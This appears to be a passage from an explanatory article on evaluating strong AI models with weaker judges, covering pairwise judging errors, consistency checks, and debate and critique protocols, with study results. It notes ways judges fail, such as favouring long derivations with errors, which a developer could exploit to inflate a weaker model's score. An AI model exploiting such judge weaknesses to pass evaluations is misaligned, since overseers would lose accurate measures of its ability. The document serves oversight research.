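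Having the judge score one solution at a time gave an error of 1.01, and using measurable features such as length gave 0.86. Comparing solutions worked best on coding, where the error was 0.14 against a baseline of 2.14, and on cybersecurity, where it was 0.26 against 1.39. The improvements in science and mathematics were not statistically significant.

The error did not grow as new models pulled further ahead of the best earlier one, which is encouraging for evaluators with weak judges. In coding, the method also beat the baseline on six closed models, including Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, even though the judge could not see their reasoning. But hiding the reasoning raised the error on open-weight models in coding from 0.18 to 0.62.

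The method failed badly when a new kind of model appeared. In early 2025, judges from the previous half-year underestimated the mathematical ability of the first reasoning models (which work through a problem at length before answering) by 2.1 to 3.0 units. The mean squared error was 6.20 for the five reasoning models and 0.24 for three others released in the same period. An underestimate of 2.5 units would predict 8% accuracy on items that a model solves half the time. Removing the reasoning text cut the reasoning models' error only to 3.37, so the text was probably not the only problem.

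The method did no better than the baseline in four of ten science and mathematics tests going back to early 2024. Adding comparisons doesn't necessarily reduce the error either. On mathematics in early 2026, the error grew as the judge received more items, which suggests a systematic bias.

The judge may favor solutions with full derivations even when the derivations contain errors. In one example from the study, GPT-OSS-20B and the stronger GLM-5.2 both found the correct energy levels in a physics problem. The judge preferred GLM-5.2's solution in both orders because it included a full derivation, but didn't notice that the derivation gave the sum of the squares of +1 and −1 as 1 instead of 2. The judge picked the stronger model here, but a developer could probably raise a weaker model's estimated ability by training it to write out more derivations.

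### Consistency checks

An evaluator can find contradictions among a model's answers without knowing which answers are right. Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023) turned this into a general test in *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*. The evaluator chooses a rule that the true answers must obey, asks the model related questions and looks for violations. For instance, a model that gives Argentina a 50% chance of winning a World Cup must give it at least a 50% chance of getting through the group stage. If the second forecast is 40%, at least one of the two is wrong, although the check can't show which.

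Consistency violations put an upper limit on accuracy. Suppose an evaluator asks 500 yes/no questions, each in a plain and a negated form, and the model contradicts itself on 40 of them. Exactly one answer in each of those 40 pairs is wrong, so at most 960 of the 1,000 answers (96%) can be right. But each of the other 460 pairs could be entirely right or entirely wrong, so the model's accuracy could be anything from 4% to 96%.

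Fluri and colleagues tested Leela Chess Zero, a chess program far stronger than any human player. Rotating or mirroring a board with no pawns or castling rights can't change who is winning, but in 0.6% of 200,000 such positions, Leela's evaluation changed by more than 0.25 on a scale from −1 (a loss) to 1 (a win). Searching eight times as many positions for each evaluation cut the number of failures by a factor of 3 to 6.6.

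The number of violations also depends on how hard the evaluator searches. A search that evolved positions to make Leela fail found up to nine times as many failures as random sampling. Two models' violation rates are therefore comparable only if the evaluator tested both on the same questions or searched equally hard for failures in both. Even then, the more consistent model may not be the more accurate one.

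*From Token Probabilities to Semantic Constraints* (2026) extends the range of rules by generating tests of negation, implication, transitivity and mutual exclusion from databases of facts. Some of these tests are more informative than others. A transitivity test might ask whether a golden retriever is a dog, whether every dog is a mammal, and whether a golden retriever is a mammal. Only one of the eight possible combinations of answers breaks the rule, so random answers would pass seven times out of eight. Random answers to a statement and its negation would pass only half the time, so passing that test is stronger evidence that a model's beliefs are coherent.

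In one test from *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs* (2026), a model writes a variation on a multiple-choice question and then has to solve it. Other tests cover the model's explanations and how it organises concepts. Models can be highly consistent on one kind of test and unstable on another, so an evaluator needs several kinds.

Consistency rules can also help label answers. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025) labels answers without human supervision, using the rule that two different answers to a question cannot both be true. But both can be false, and a labelling that marks one of two wrong answers as true still satisfies the rule.

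### Debate and critique

In a *debate*, two models argue for opposing answers in front of a weaker judge, who may be a person or another model. The hope is that an opponent will expose flaws that the judge would have missed. Debate is usually compared with *consultancy*, in which a single model argues for one answer.

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) describes two 2024 studies with different results. Akbir Khan and colleagues found that debate helped weaker judges when the debaters could read a passage that the judge could not. Zachary Kenton and colleagues found small or no gains when the judge could see everything. In the first study, debaters could help by quoting the hidden passage, which doesn't require the judge to follow a difficult argument. An evaluator with a weak judge usually faces the second, harder situation, in which the judge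 can read the whole answer but can't tell whether it is right.

Elasky and colleagues studied that situation with a different format. One model proposes an answer, a second copy of that model agrees or disagrees as the critic, and the judge decides whether the answer is correct. Neither copy has to argue against its own assessment. The first two pairings in the table solved visual logic puzzles, and the other three wrote programs. The last column compares debate with consultancy using macro-F1, which gives equal weight to the judge's performance on right and wrong answers.

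| Debating model | Judge | Debater's own solve rate | Judge's own solve rate | Gain from debate (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | 62.5% | 12.5% | 14.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.5 | 60.5% | 28.8% | 15.7 |
| Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | 73.7% | 65.2% | 14.0 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | GPT-OSS-20B | 67.7% | 59.0% | 1.4 |
| Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | 65.2% | 52.0% | −0.2 |

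The gain for Qwen3.5-122B fell to 7.3 points with a simpler prompt. In all three successful pairings, the judge accepted fewer wrong answers and rejected about as many right ones as before. The critic's first message produced almost all of the benefit, so an evaluator can skip the later rounds of argument.

Elasky and colleagues conclude that a critic helps only if it is better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones and the judge checks the critic's claims instead of just summarising them. Neither condition held in the last two pairings. GPT-OSS-20B had checked the answer itself in 67% to 82% of its correct verdicts without a critic, but in only 16% to 31% with one. Five pairings are too few to establish the rule, particularly because the researchers derived it from the same results it explains.

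*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which Claude Opus 4.5 argued both sides of questions about little-known scientific and technological developments. Debate raised human judges' accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%, while hearing from a single adviser made no significant difference. Accuracy started below 50% partly because the experiment deliberately included many people with mistaken beliefs about the topic. Even after a debate, the judges did only somewhat better than guessing.

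Debate made some model judges more accurate and others less accurate. GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 84.8% to 90.4%, while that of Gemma-3-4B, a much smaller model, fell from 72.3% to 47.5%. Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, though this could have been chance. A judge's accuracy before the debate matters because the more questions it already gets right, the more correct answers persuasive arguments for the wrong side could overturn.

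A single adviser may be riskier than a debate. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), GPT-4o and the small Qwen2.5-7B judged claims about Covid and climate change. An adviser arguing for the right answer helped them more than a debate did, but one arguing for the wrong answer made their judgments much less accurate. An evaluator who doesn't know the right answer can't tell which kind of adviser the judge has.

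Very weak judges may do better when the models work through their disagreement together than when they debate. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) reports that collaboration beat debate by 6.3 points for the weakest judge but trailed it by 3.7 and 2.8 points for two stronger ones. Those figures come from one pair of arguing models. With a second pair, the judge's ability made no significant difference.

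Judges can also mistake a well-written argument for a true one. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs* (2025) found that debaters persuaded judges more easily when arguing for positions they believed. But when GPT-5-chat compared individual arguments, it preferred those that models had written against their own beliefs and rated them clearer and more relevant. An evaluator should therefore ask the judge whether a specific claim is true, not which side argued better.

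Letting several judges discuss a case can make their verdicts less accurate. Carro and colleagues told some copies of Claude Sonnet 4 to start from true beliefs and others from false ones, then had them deliberate in threes after a debate. Requiring them to agree cut the panels' accuracy from 49.0% to 44.0%. When agreement was optional, judges who were the only one on their panel with the right answer gave it up 25.8% of the time, while those who were the only one with a wrong answer corrected it only 17.7% of the time. This pattern reversed in panels of different models. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* suggests that discussion can mislead judges because a confident speaker may persuade the others with a bad argument, and an early claim may shape the rest of the discussion. Having the judges vote separately avoids both problems.

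Before relying on a critic, an evaluator can test it on similar questions with known answers. If the critic is no better than the judge at spotting wrong answers in this test, it probably won't help on the real questions either. Doing better than the judge is weaker evidence, because the critic may lose its advantage on harder questions. The critic should support each objection with evidence that others can check, because a valid counterexample proves the answer wrong even if the judge is not persuaded.
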